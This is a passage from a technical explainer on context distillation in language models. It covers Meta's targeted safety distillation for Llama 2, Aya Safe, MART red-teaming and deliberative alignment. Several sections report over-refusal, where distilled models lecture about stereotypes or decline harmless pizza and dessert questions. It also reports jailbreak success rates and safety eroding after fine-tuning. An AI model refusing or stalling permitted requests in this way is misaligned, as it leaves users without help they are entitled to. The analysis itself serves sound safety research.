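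Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time. The full prompt beat a prompt with only one conversation 56% of the time on the 13B model and 53% on the 52B model. Distillation therefore seems to have reduced quality about as much as cutting the prompt to a single conversation did. Askell and colleagues call this weak evidence of a loss. The raters also saw little difference between the 13B and 52B models, which the researchers attribute to the raters' limited training and incentive to work quickly. The raters may also have missed some of the quality lost in distillation.

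Distillation also did better than fine-tuning on the prompt in a test where the model had to pick the more helpful, honest or harmless answer from each of about 200 pairs. But most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers added two sample conversations to the context after training. This fits the counting example, in which the fine-tuned model could continue a pattern only after someone had started it. Distillation therefore offers less to a developer who can include a short prompt in every conversation than to one who wants no prompt.

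### Training on sampled answers

Developers of chat models often use the simpler form shown earlier with the moon-landing request, which needs only the text of the teacher's answers. *Prompt Distillation*, a guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers a fine-tuning service, gives an example in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is both teacher and student. A long prompt explains how to label text with one of 13 language codes, including how to handle numbers, computer code and mixed languages. After training, the model returns the language code without seeing the prompt.

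This procedure minimises the same kind of KL divergence as the 2021 version. The identity given earlier for rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies again, with the prompted model's distribution in place of the best-of-n one. For a question $x$ and a prompt $c$, the average fine-tuning loss over the teacher's answers is, up to a constant,

$$D_{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

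The loss is therefore lowest when the student, without the prompt, answers exactly as the teacher does with it. This assumes that the developer samples the teacher's answers at a temperature of 1. At a lower temperature, the student learns to favour the teacher's most likely answers more strongly than the teacher does.

The two forms of context distillation compare teacher and student on different text. Askell and colleagues used text from a corpus, while the sampled form uses the teacher's own answers. Unless the student matches the teacher perfectly, it will match best on the kind of text it saw in training, so the teacher's answers are the better choice if the goal is to write similar ones.

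The sampled form mainly loses information at each token. Suppose the teacher gives "Sorry", "Sure" and all other first tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student currently gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Each training step moves the student's score for a token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. One example is enough to find the right direction when the target is the teacher's whole distribution, but sampling a token sets the target to 1 for that token and 0 for everything else.

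| Training target | How often | Push on "Sorry" | Push on "Sure" | Push on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" sampled | 70% | +0.8 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| "Sure" sampled | 20% | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Another token sampled | 10% | −0.2 | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Average of samples | | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Whole distribution | every time | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The average is the same, but one example in five pushes the student in the wrong direction, towards "Sure". The errors cancel only over many examples, so the sampled form needs more data to learn the same thing.

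Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) made the same objection to sampled answers in *Learning by Distilling Context*. As a compromise, they drew 100 tokens from the teacher's distribution at each position and used the frequencies as the target. In the example above, this would give the estimate for "Sorry" a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.46 for a single draw. The 100-token estimate is unbiased, while the top-50 method is exact for common tokens but does not distinguish between rare ones.

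Training on sampled answers has practical advantages that probably matter more for chat models. It works with ordinary fine-tuning software and with a teacher whose token probabilities are unavailable. The developer can also read the answers and discard some before training, and targeted context distillation depends on this filtering.

### Distilling instructions, examples and reasoning

Snell and colleagues turned context distillation into a general method for teaching a model things it can do only with help in its context. The developer supplies four things: a source of inputs $x$, a template $T$ that turns each input into the teacher's prompt, a shorter template $S$ for the student, and a rule $f$ that picks out the part of the teacher's output worth learning. The loss is

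$$-\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0(\cdot \mid T(x))}\big[\log p_\theta(f(y) \mid S(x))\big]$$

The form used by Askell and colleagues is the special case in which the student sees only $x$ and learns the whole output.

The table shows the main results, with Rouge-L scores for the language tasks and accuracy in per cent for the other rows. Rouge-L measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference.

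| What the teacher's context added | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples for ten language tasks | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 |
| Four worked database queries | 0.3 | 22.1 | 27.7 |
| Eight worked database queries | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 |
| Written steps for eight-digit addition | 0 | 95 | 93 |

On the language tasks, the student recovered about three quarters of the benefit of the instructions while processing one eleventh as many tokens. Its low starting score means little, because its input didn't indicate which task to perform.

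The database experiment, in which models turned English questions into SQL queries, is the better comparison of distillation with ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning directly on the same examples gave an accuracy of only 13.4% with four examples and 18.9% with eight. Distillation probably does better because it produces much more training data. The teacher uses the few human examples to answer many new questions, which a model can also generate, and the student learns from those answers.

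For addition, the teacher wrote out its working and the rule $f$ removed everything except the final answer, so the student had to learn to give the sum directly. Distillation reached 95% accuracy, compared with 72% and 61% for two ways of fine-tuning on the same worked examples. The result carried over only partly to a much larger general-purpose model with 11 billion parameters, whose accuracy on direct eight-digit addition rose from 1% to 17%. Its accuracy on simple word problems involving addition also rose, from 17% to 30%. Snell and colleagues mixed general instruction data into its training to prevent forgetting, and its score on other tasks stayed about the same.

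Distillation can also copy a prompt's influence on style. Snell and colleagues gave a teacher the openings of negative film reviews with an instruction to end on a positive note. Distillation raised the student's average sentiment score from 0.24 to 0.96, about as high as the teacher's. With a neutral instruction, the score rose to only 0.34.

In one test, the student had to choose among four tasks according to an index number in its input. The researchers trained it on one set of numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number appeared in training only with inputs for its own task, the student scored 68% with the right number and 61% with a wrong one, because it had mostly learned to recognise the type of input and ignore the number. When every number appeared with all four types of input, the scores were 70% and 16%. The student attaches the new behaviour to whatever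 feature of the training prompts predicts it, so the choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of context.

### Keeping an instruction in force over many turns

Meta used a variant called Ghost Attention to fix a different problem in Llama 2-Chat. Early versions of the model followed an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" for a turn or two and then stopped. Repeating the instruction in every message would prevent this but take up space in the context. Ghost Attention trains the model to behave as if every message included the instruction.

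Meta's team started with existing conversations, with user messages $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and assistant messages $a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}$. They added an instruction $s$ to every user message and sampled a final answer from the latest chat model:

$$y^* \sim p(\cdot \mid s{+}u_1, a_1, s{+}u_2, a_2, \dots, s{+}u_n)$$

For training, they removed the instruction from every message except the first and minimised

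$$-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid s{+}u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \dots, u_n)$$

The loss covers only the final answer. The earlier assistant messages may not follow the instruction, so training on them would teach the model to ignore it.

Unlike in other forms of context distillation, the student still sees the instruction once. The parameters therefore only have to store a general tendency to follow instructions from many messages ago, rather than a specific instruction such as sounding like Napoleon. That tendency can also apply to instructions that never appeared in training.

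The training instructions combined hobbies, languages and public figures. Meta's team had the chat model generate the lists of hobbies and figures so that it would not have to imitate somebody it knew nothing about. They also shortened half of the instructions, for example to "Figure: Napoleon". Human evaluators then tested whether the model could still refer to its assigned hobby or figure later in the conversation:

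| Turn | Without Ghost Attention | With Ghost Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 6 | 0% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the test was easy because evaluators asked direct questions, such as "What is your favorite hobby?", and covered only two kinds of instruction, both of which had appeared in training. A model could pass without staying in character the rest of the time. For new kinds of instruction, such as always answering with a haiku, Meta gives sample conversations in which the model complied throughout, but does not report a success rate.

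### Can the student do better than the prompted model?

A student that minimises the loss perfectly is identical to the prompted teacher, so the teacher's performance should be the limit. The student performed worse than the teacher in most of Snell and colleagues' experiments. Askell and colleagues raise a related worry that prompts in general may only lead a model to imitate something in its training data. For example, a prompt can produce an assistant that sounds honest while falsely implying that it can book a flight.

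The student sometimes scores slightly higher than the teacher, as in the addition experiment, where the student scored 95% and the teacher 93%. The difference may be noise, but it could also come from how the student picks its answers. Suppose a teacher gives the right sum in 70% of its samples and spreads its errors over many wrong sums. A student that matches it perfectly also assigns 70% to the right sum, so if it always gives its most probable answer, it is right every time. Taking the most common answer among the teacher's samples would achieve the same, so the student has not learned anything that was missing from the teacher.

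A student can also learn different information from several teachers. Snell and colleagues tested this on databases with descriptions so long that only four worked examples fit in the context. Each time, they gave the teacher four examples chosen at random from a set of eight. The student's accuracy, with four examples in its own prompt, rose from 14.2% to 16.2%, with reported uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.6 points. This is modest evidence that distillation can combine more examples than one context can hold.

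Going clearly beyond the prompted model seems to require a different training target. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, used two opposed prompts. The positive prompt $c_+$ told the model to follow strict ethical guidelines, and the negative prompt $c_-$ told it that it could generate anything. The model wrote one answer under each. The researchers then scored each answer by how much more probable it was under the positive prompt:

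$$\log \frac{p(y \mid c_+, x)}{p(y \mid c_-, x)}$$

They trained the model with a version of DPO in which the difference between the two scores determines how far apart to push the answers.

Training with the score above as the reward can move a model further in the direction set by the two prompts than the positive prompt does by itself. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 40% of the time by default, 70% with the positive prompt and 10% with the negative one. Plain context distillation would train it toward 70%. With reinforcement learning on the score and a KL penalty of weight $\lambda = 1$, the optimal solution would multiply the default odds of refusal, 2 to 3, by 21, so the model would refuse 93% of the time. With $\lambda = 2$, it would refuse 75% of the time.

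Liu and colleagues compared a 7B Llama 2 model trained with their method to a context-distilled one on harmful requests. GPT-4 rated their model's answers better in 42% of cases and worse in 15%, with the rest tied. Their model also beat what appears to be the untrained model using the positive prompt, by 47% to 18%. A separate model scored harmfulness, where lower is better, and gave the 7B starting model 6.28, the context-distilled one 3.58 and theirs 1.92. At 13B the scores were 6.05, 0.04 and −1.11, so context distillation alone achieved most of the improvement. Liu and colleagues used context distillation as a baseline for their rival method, and another team might have got better results from it, for example with a better prompt.

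In 2021, Askell and colleagues suggested repeating the process by giving the distilled model the prompt again and using that model as the next teacher. This can raise the limit only if the prompt still changes the model's behaviour after the first round, so a model that already refuses everything the prompt tells it to refuse would gain nothing.

### Is it worth doing before reinforcement learning?

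Anthropic soon dropped the step. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) took their new models straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They had seen little benefit from context distillation, because the improvement from reinforcement learning was "much more significant", and they had also improved their pretrained models in the meantime. They give no figures comparing runs with and without the step, so the claim rests on their judgement.

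The judgement applies to one use of context distillation, preparing a general-purpose assistant for a long run of reinforcement learning. Another procedure in the same paper closely matches Snell and colleagues' template, though the paper does not call it context distillation. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then fine-tune a pretrained model on the request and the rewritten answer, leaving out the principle and the criticism. They did this for 182,831 requests, with four revisions of each answer.

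The resulting model was less helpful than models trained by reinforcement learning for helpfulness alone or for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It was less harmful than the first of these but more harmful than the second. Reinforcement learning then improved it considerably. *Constitutional AI* explains that the supervised stage is meant to shift the model's answers toward the desired kind beforehand, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and less training.

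Context distillation served a similar purpose in Anthropic's earlier work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues began with no other assistant, so their raters talked to the context-distilled 52B model. Those conversations yielded the first 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues trained the first reward models on them. The distilled model also generated the candidate answers for best-of-16 sampling and was the starting point for reinforcement learning. Raters clearly preferred the models trained with reinforcement learning, but making the distilled model had required no comparisons, only a prompt that two people wrote without much care.

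Context distillation is less necessary for collecting comparisons today, because a developer who already has a good chat model can use that model instead. It is still useful for difficult prompts, because both reinforcement learning and rejection sampling need a good answer among the samples. If a model answers a dangerous request well only 1% of the time, 16 draws include a good answer about 15% of the time. If distillation first raises the rate to 30%, four draws include one 76% of the time. Meta used safety context distillation this way for Llama 2, to quickly get acceptable answers to hard adversarial prompts and then improve those answers through later training.

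## Why is safety context distillation applied only to selected answers?

A safety preprompt improves bad answers more reliably than good ones. When Meta trained Llama 2-Chat, preprompts made many unsafe answers safe but also turned some accurate, harmless answers into vague lectures. Meta therefore used safety preprompts only with adversarial prompts, and kept a preprompted answer for training only if the safety reward model scored it above the model's ordinary answer.

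### How Meta wrote the preprompts

Meta generated its generic preprompts automatically from templates, filling in adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" or "wise". Touvron and colleagues expected the model to associate these words with good traits and show those traits in its answers. In one preprompt, Meta forbids insensitive, sexist or racist answers and adds that pointing out what is wrong with a question is better than replying "I don't know". In another, Meta says only that the user's question has been flagged as unsafe and asks for a safe and positive response.

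Meta could also write more specific preprompts, because its annotators had labelled each adversarial prompt with a risk category. The categories fall into three broad groups: criminal activities, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or finance. A specific preprompt names the category and gives the model a template for its answer.

| Risk category | What the answer template asks for |
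|---|---|
| Criminal or fraudulent content | Deal with any immediate danger, for example by pointing to law enforcement; refuse, citing the policy on illegal activities; suggest legal alternatives; invite the user to rephrase |
| False information | Refute the misinformation; give evidence with sources; point to further reading |
| Explicit content | Offer support if the user is a victim of violence or abuse; refuse to write explicit sexual or violent material |

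Using templates like these in a deployed product would require a classifier to label every incoming message. Context distillation avoids this because only the teacher receives the label. The student learns to give the resulting answer from the user's message alone.

Generic preprompts raised the safety reward model's scores, and preprompts with answer templates raised them further. But a higher score does not guarantee that the model followed the template. One prompt requested a guide claiming that the moon landing was faked, and the template instructed the model to refute the misinformation and supply evidence. The model refused and recommended fact-checking, but never mentioned the moon. With a generic preprompt, it said that the landing was real. Touvron and colleagues present the pair as an example of the template's advantage, though the generic answer arguably did more of what the template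 asked.

### When a preprompt makes an answer worse

Touvron and colleagues give an example in which a user asks whether the Republican Party is depicted as an elephant because its members are fat and lazy. Without a preprompt, the model answers no and explains that the symbol comes from a 19th-century cartoon by Thomas Nast. After context distillation, the model responds with an objection to political stereotyping, a remark that people come in all shapes and sizes, and a call for respectful dialogue, but doesn't explain where the elephant came from.

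In another example, a user asks, "Why do people think I like fried chicken?" The original answer lists possible reasons, including a stereotype about African Americans, and warns against such assumptions. The distilled answer gives the warning without answering the question, which the researchers count as a false refusal.

They explain these failures as the model giving too much weight to the preprompt. If the preprompt says that somebody has flagged the question as unsafe, the model may respond as if there were a problem, even when the best response is a plain correction or a piece of history.

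Applying safety preprompts to ordinary requests led to more false refusals, so Meta limited them to adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke unsafe answers. Preprompts could still produce bad results when the model already handled an adversarial prompt well. For example, the ordinary answer to the elephant question rejects the insult in the question and gives the user some useful information.

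Touvron and colleagues at Meta compared safety scores before and after adding context distillation. Answers that had scored low improved considerably, while those that had scored high sometimes got worse. They therefore used the method only where it raised the score.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the preprompt did nothing, because of regression to the mean. Scores vary by chance between answers to the same prompt, so a very low-scoring answer will usually be followed by a higher-scoring one, and a very high-scoring answer by a lower-scoring one.

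Suppose the scores of two ordinary answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.6. If the first answer is two standard deviations below average, the second will on average be only 1.2 below, an apparent gain of 0.8 standard deviations. An answer that started equally far above average would show an apparent loss of the same size. A fair test would compare the preprompted answer with a second ordinary answer, but Meta reports no such comparison. Scores did rise across the whole set of prompts, which regression to the mean can't explain, so the preprompts had some effect. The evidence that they damage good answers comes more from the examples than from the scores.

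### A choice between two answers

For an adversarial prompt $x$ and a preprompt $c$, the developer needs one ordinary answer and one preprompted answer:

$$y_0 \sim p(y \mid x), \qquad y_c \sim p(y \mid c, x)$$

The rule for choosing the training answer is then

$$y^* = \begin{cases} y_c & \text{if } r_s(x, y_c) > r_s(x, y_0) \\ y_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_s$ is the safety reward model's score. Both scores use the original prompt $x$, since the student will never see the preprompt. The developer could also drop the prompt from training when the ordinary answer wins. Touvron and colleagues say that they kept the preprompted answer only where it scored higher, but not whether they trained on the ordinary answer in the other cases.

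The table applies the rule to four adversarial prompts with invented scores. The scores run from 0 to 1, as in Meta's examples, because the function $\sigma$ maps raw scores to that range.

| Prompt | Ordinary answer | Preprompted answer | Kept for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a scam email | Writes it: 0.05 | Declines and explains why: 0.90 | Preprompted |
| Explain how to hot-wire a car | Gives some steps and a warning: 0.30 | Suggests a locksmith: 0.75 | Preprompted |
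| Write a guide saying the moon landing was faked | Declines and explains the evidence: 0.93 | Declines curtly: 0.80 | Ordinary |
| Is the party's symbol an elephant because its members are fat and lazy? | Explains the cartoon: 0.85 | Warns against stereotypes: 0.88 | Preprompted |

The ordinary answers average 0.53 and the preprompted ones 0.83. The selected answers average 0.87, since taking the higher score for each prompt can never produce a lower average than using either column alone. The rule picks the better answer for the first three prompts. For the fourth, it picks the worse answer because that answer has the higher score, so the average still rises.

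This is best-of-2 sampling with one change: the two candidates come from different distributions. If $F_0(r)$ and $F_c(r)$ are the probabilities that an ordinary and a preprompted answer score at most $r$, and ties are negligible, the selected answers follow the distribution

$$p^*(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,F_c(r_s(x,y)) + p(y \mid c, x)\,F_0(r_s(x,y))$$

The first term covers cases where $y$ is the ordinary answer and beats the preprompted one, and the second covers cases where $y$ is the preprompted answer and beats the ordinary one. If the preprompt has no effect, the two distributions are the same and the formula reduces to $2u\,p(y \mid x)$, the earlier result for best-of-$n$ sampling with $n = 2$. The second term makes the method useful on hard prompts because it allows the method to select good answers that the model would almost never write without the preprompt.

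The formula also shows how much the selection step adds to plain context distillation. Suppose that the scores of both answers are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the preprompt shifts the average score by $\delta$. The expected score of the selected answer, compared with an ordinary one, is

$$\delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + \sqrt{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

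where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution function.

| Average effect of the preprompt | Preprompted answer wins | Gain, plain distillation | Gain, targeted distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.56 |
| +1 | 76% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| +2 | 92% | 2.00 | 2.05 |

Selection matters most where the preprompt is useless or harmful, and adds very little where the preprompt helps a lot. This fits Meta's description of the rule as a way to keep the preprompt's benefit on prompts the model handles very badly while limiting the damage on other prompts.

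The second row implies that even a meaningless preprompt would appear to raise scores by more than half a standard deviation, because choosing the better of two answers raises scores by itself. To measure what the preprompt contributes, a developer should therefore compare targeted distillation with best-of-2 sampling from the ordinary model, as well as with no selection.

### How well the safety score makes this choice

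When annotators compared answers to adversarial prompts for Meta's safety data, they also marked whether each answer was safe. Touvron and colleagues used these labels to measure the reward model's accuracy on three kinds of answer pairs.

| Pair of answers | Share of the safety data | Reward model agrees with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
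| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

This 94.3% is a separate result from the equal figure given earlier for pairs in which one answer was significantly better.

These results suggest that the selection rule works well for its main purpose. If the ordinary answer is unsafe and the preprompted one is safe, the reward model will almost always score the safe one higher. If both are safe and the preprompt has only made the answer vague, its choice is not much better than chance.

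In a made-up example of 100 adversarial prompts, the preprompt turns an unsafe answer into a safe one on 40. On another 50, both answers are safe, and a person would prefer the ordinary answer in half of these cases. On the last 10, both are unsafe. If Meta's accuracy figures apply, the rule would miss about 2 of the 40 safety improvements. It would also keep about 11 of the 25 preprompted answers that are worse than the safe ordinary ones. Most of these mistakes would therefore make the model less useful rather than less safe.

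The figures may not carry over exactly. Meta's test pairs came from two variants of the model, with no preprompt to distinguish them, and annotators often disagree about which of two safe answers is better, so some of the reward model's apparent errors are probably noise in the annotators' choices. But preprompted answers tend to share a style, with phrases about respect and responsibility. If the reward model associates that style with safety, its errors will favour the preprompted answer. Choosing between two candidates carries little risk of the extreme over-optimisation that comes from picking among thousands, but a consistent bias can still affect the choice.

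Meta tried to improve its safety reward model by adding a loss term that trained it to distinguish safe from unsafe answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, the share of unsafe answers that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, but its accuracy in choosing between two safe answers rose only from 56.0% to 56.9%.

A more basic limitation is that the safety score doesn't measure helpfulness. Annotators working on the safety data picked the safest answer, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly might prefer an empty answer to an informative one. Touvron and colleagues give several examples with both scores:

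| Request | Answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does a Ponzi scheme work, and how do its masterminds set it up? | Explains the steps and warns that it is illegal | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, and say whether she wants a slice after work | Plays the part | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| The same | Declines and asks for respectful language | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| What does "sex in a pan" (a dessert) taste like? | Describes a savoury Thai dish | 0.53 | 0.18 |
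| The same | Warns against sexual activity with a pan | 0.92 | 0.07 |

The pizza and dessert answers came from models trained with different amounts of safety data, not from context distillation, but the reward model scores an answer the same way wherever it comes from. If these had been the two candidates for each request, the rule would have kept the refusal to talk about pizza and the warning about the pan. Both requests are harmless, so the safety score alone would not have stopped the preprompt from making answers to ordinary questions worse. Meta also needed to restrict the method to adversarial prompts.

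The Ponzi question is a harder case because Meta considers the explanation unsafe. A refusal to help cheat car buyers scored 0.95 for safety, so a similar refusal to explain Ponzi schemes would probably score well above the explanation's 0.21. Anyone who considers the explanation ordinary consumer education would see this as a false refusal, but the reward model's scores can only reflect the guidelines that its annotators followed.

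The rule also has no minimum score. If both answers are unsafe, a preprompted answer that scores 0.20 still goes into the training data when the ordinary one scores 0.10. A developer could prevent this by requiring every selected answer to pass a fixed threshold. Going by Meta's test, the 0.5 cut-off would remove about nine in ten unsafe answers.

Requiring the preprompted answer to win by a margin would address the opposite problem. In the four-prompt example, a margin of 0.1 keeps the large improvements on the scam email and the car, and retains the original explanation of the elephant. This should work if real safety improvements raise the score a lot and vague rewrites raise it only a little. The preprompted answer to the dessert question would still replace the original, because it scores 0.39 higher. Adding the helpfulness score would help on the pizza question, where that score falls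 from 0.84 to 0.04, but on the dessert question the two helpfulness scores are close because both answers are poor.

Meta combined the two scores in PPO, but not in a way that would solve this problem, because PPO also rewarded only safety on adversarial prompts. It used the safety score for prompts tagged as potentially unsafe and for any answer whose safety score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else.

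### What Meta left unmeasured

Touvron and colleagues report how preprompts changed the safety scores, but they don't compare final models trained with targeted distillation, plain distillation and neither. They also don't say how many prompts they used, how often the preprompted answer was selected, or how much the selection step reduced false refusals. The same reward model selected the answers and produced the scores, so higher scores are weak evidence that people would prefer the selected answers.

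It is also unclear when the step took place. One passage introduces context distillation as a final refinement of the RLHF pipeline, while another describes it as a quick way to get safer answers that RLHF can then improve. The order matters because distillation could teach the model a vague style, which further training could correct only if it came afterwards.

Human raters later tested Llama 2-Chat on about 2,000 adversarial prompts and found few safety violations. That result reflects all of Meta's safety training, including human-written examples, rejection sampling and PPO, so it can't show what context distillation contributed.

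### Was Llama 2-Chat tested without its safety prompt?

The obvious way to test safety context distillation is to run the model without any safety prompts. In their human comparisons of helpfulness, however, Touvron and colleagues put a system prompt before each request, telling Llama 2-Chat to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. They don't say whether they also used this prompt in the human safety evaluation. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* that all the evaluations of Llama 2-Chat in Meta's report used it.

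Such a prompt can considerably change the outcome of a comparison between models. In the main comparison, Meta gave ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat. When Meta repeated the test without ChatGPT's prompt, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, so the raters evidently liked ChatGPT's answers better when it had the prompt. Meta reports no matching test of Llama 2-Chat without its prompt.

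Lyu and colleagues tested the 7B model on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, an existing benchmark, and 400 from DirectHarm4, a set they made from four categories that tend to expose weaknesses in fine-tuned models. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and they counted an attack as successful if the answer received a 5. They also tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All the figures are percentages and describe the model as Meta released it.

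| Test | Without the safety prompt | With the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, AdvBench | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Successful attacks, DirectHarm4 | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| Correct answers, GSM8K | 20.32 | 6.52 |

Without the safety prompt, one AdvBench request and 11 DirectHarm4 requests succeeded, so most of the model's safety on these requests doesn't depend on the prompt. Successful distillation should produce this result, though Meta's other safety training would too. The requests were also direct demands, which are easier to recognise than the role-play, false premises and metaphors that Meta's annotators used. An automated attack that searches for text to make the model comply succeeded 4% of the time without the safety prompt and 2% with it.

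A developer might want to remove the prompt because it reduced the 7B model's correct answers on the mathematics problems by more than two thirds, even though those problems have nothing to do with safety. Training the behaviour into the parameters could avoid this loss, or it could preserve some of it even without the prompt. Finding out which happened here would require a version of the model that had the same training apart from context distillation.

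Further training can also weaken safety learned this way. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on mathematics problems without a safety prompt, and the rate of successful attacks on DirectHarm4 rose from 2.75% to 11.00%. Adding the safety prompt only during testing lowered the rate to 1.08%, but using it during both fine-tuning and testing resulted in a rate of 18.08%, probably because the model learned to associate the prompt with simply answering the question.

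They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when the model is in use. Context distillation also leaves the prompt out of the training input, so a developer can combine it with a safety prompt at deployment. A developer whose model will be fine-tuned by other people has good reason to do both, at least where the drop in mathematics performance is acceptable.

### Safety distillation in many languages

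*Aya Model* (Üstün, Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest measurement of what safety context distillation adds. Aya is an open model with 13 billion parameters that follows instructions in 101 languages. The researchers, led by the non-profit lab Cohere For AI, made a second version, Aya Safe, by adding safety-distilled answers to the fine-tuning data. Human experts found that this reduced harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%. Comparing the versions with and without this data isolates the effect of distillation much better than Meta's results do.

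The extra data lowered Aya's scores on general benchmarks by 0.2 to 3.2 points. On 200 open-ended requests, human raters preferred Aya Safe 28% of the time and the original Aya 36%, and rated the two equally in the remaining 36%. The gap was larger with GPT-4 as the judge, at 50% to 38% in favor of the original.

Üstün and colleagues checked whether false refusals explained the preference for the original. They read Aya Safe's English and Turkish answers and found only one arguable case, a refusal to give harmless financial advice. They don't offer another explanation for the preference. They suspect that benchmark scores fell because the distilled training answers were repetitive and covered a narrow range of subjects. If they are right, Meta's selection rule would not have prevented the drop. The rule compares two answers to one prompt, so thousands of refusals could pass that are individually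 fine but nearly identical. A developer would also have to limit repetition across the dataset or, as the researchers suggest, use more varied prompts and a stronger multilingual teacher.

Distillation taught Aya Safe to refuse malicious requests, but in one test it did not make the model's other text noticeably less toxic. The researchers gave both versions of the model ordinary sentence openings in 14 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. Both versions had an 8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation. The adversarial prompts were also machine translations from English, so they may miss what speakers of other languages consider harmful.

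Training on good answers doesn't guarantee a safe model. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training open models on refusals written by o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in response to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. The training was meant to transfer o1-mini's resistance to attacks, but according to the title, it compromised safety instead. The result doesn't apply directly to Llama 2 or Aya, because the refusals came from another company's model and no safety preprompt was used. But it shows that developers need to test the trained model on new prompts, since a reward model's scores for the training answers don't show how the trained model will generalise from them.

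### Filtering on more than a comparison of safety scores

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) use a stricter filter in *MART* (multi-round automatic red-teaming). One language model writes adversarial prompts and another answers them. An answer enters the second model's training data only if it passes thresholds for both safety and helpfulness. The first model trains on the prompts that drew unsafe answers, so the attacks improve along with the defence. After four rounds, the rate of safety violations had fallen by up to 84.7%, while helpfulness on ordinary prompts stayed stable.

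The helpfulness threshold addresses the problem that Meta's rule leaves open. A vague lecture about stereotypes might pass on safety, but it should fail on helpfulness if that reward model is accurate. Fixed thresholds also reject both candidates when both are bad, though this may remove the hardest prompts from the training data. The 84.7% reduction comes from the whole process of repeated attack and training, so it doesn't isolate the double filter's effect.

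OpenAI's version trains the model on reasoning as well as answers. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues give a reasoning model a request and the relevant parts of a written safety specification, which explains what the model should refuse and what it should help with. The model reasons about the request using this text, then answers. A judge model, also given the specification, scores the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones. They then remove the specification from the prompts, fine-tune the model on the remaining reasoning and answers, and then apply reinforcement learning.

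Like targeted context distillation, the procedure samples answers with a helpful text in context, filters them, and trains the model without the text. But a preprompt that asks for a "responsible" assistant gives the model and the reward model no way to distinguish an insulting question from a dangerous one. A detailed specification can instruct the model to answer insulting questions and refuse dangerous ones, and the judge can check the answer against that instruction. Training on the reasoning also teaches the student to recall the relevant rule before it answers, so it can apply the rule to requests unlike those in its training data. The quality of the specification and the judge therefore matters more, because an overly cautious rule will produce false refusals that the judge approves.

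## Does it help to distil on answers the model writes without the prompt?

In ordinary context distillation, the copy of the model that sees the prompt writes the training answers. The student learns to continue those answers, but in use it has to continue its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompted copy begins 1% of its replies to dangerous requests with "Sure", while the student does so 60% of the time before training. About ten of every 1,000 training answers will begin with "Sure". Training will make the opening much rarer, but if the student still uses it in 5% of replies, it will have had only those ten examples of how to continue.

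Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning largely avoids it when a model trains on its own best answers, because the model wrote them without any added text. Several teams have tried to avoid it in context distillation too.

### How on-policy distillation works

In on-policy context distillation, the student answers the request $x$ without the prompt. The developer then runs the teacher, the copy that sees the prompt $c$, over this answer to obtain its probabilities for the next token at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the updated student answers the next batch. One version of the loss is

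$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid c, x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\big)$$

In the example, about 600 of the first 1,000 answers would begin with "Sure". For each of these, the teacher provides a target for the next token, which might favour turning to a refusal. As the student starts fewer answers with "Sure", fewer of the training answers start that way too, so the training text keeps matching what the student writes.

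The method resembles reinforcement learning. Summed over a whole answer, and with a teacher that starts as a copy of the student, minimising this loss is the same as maximising

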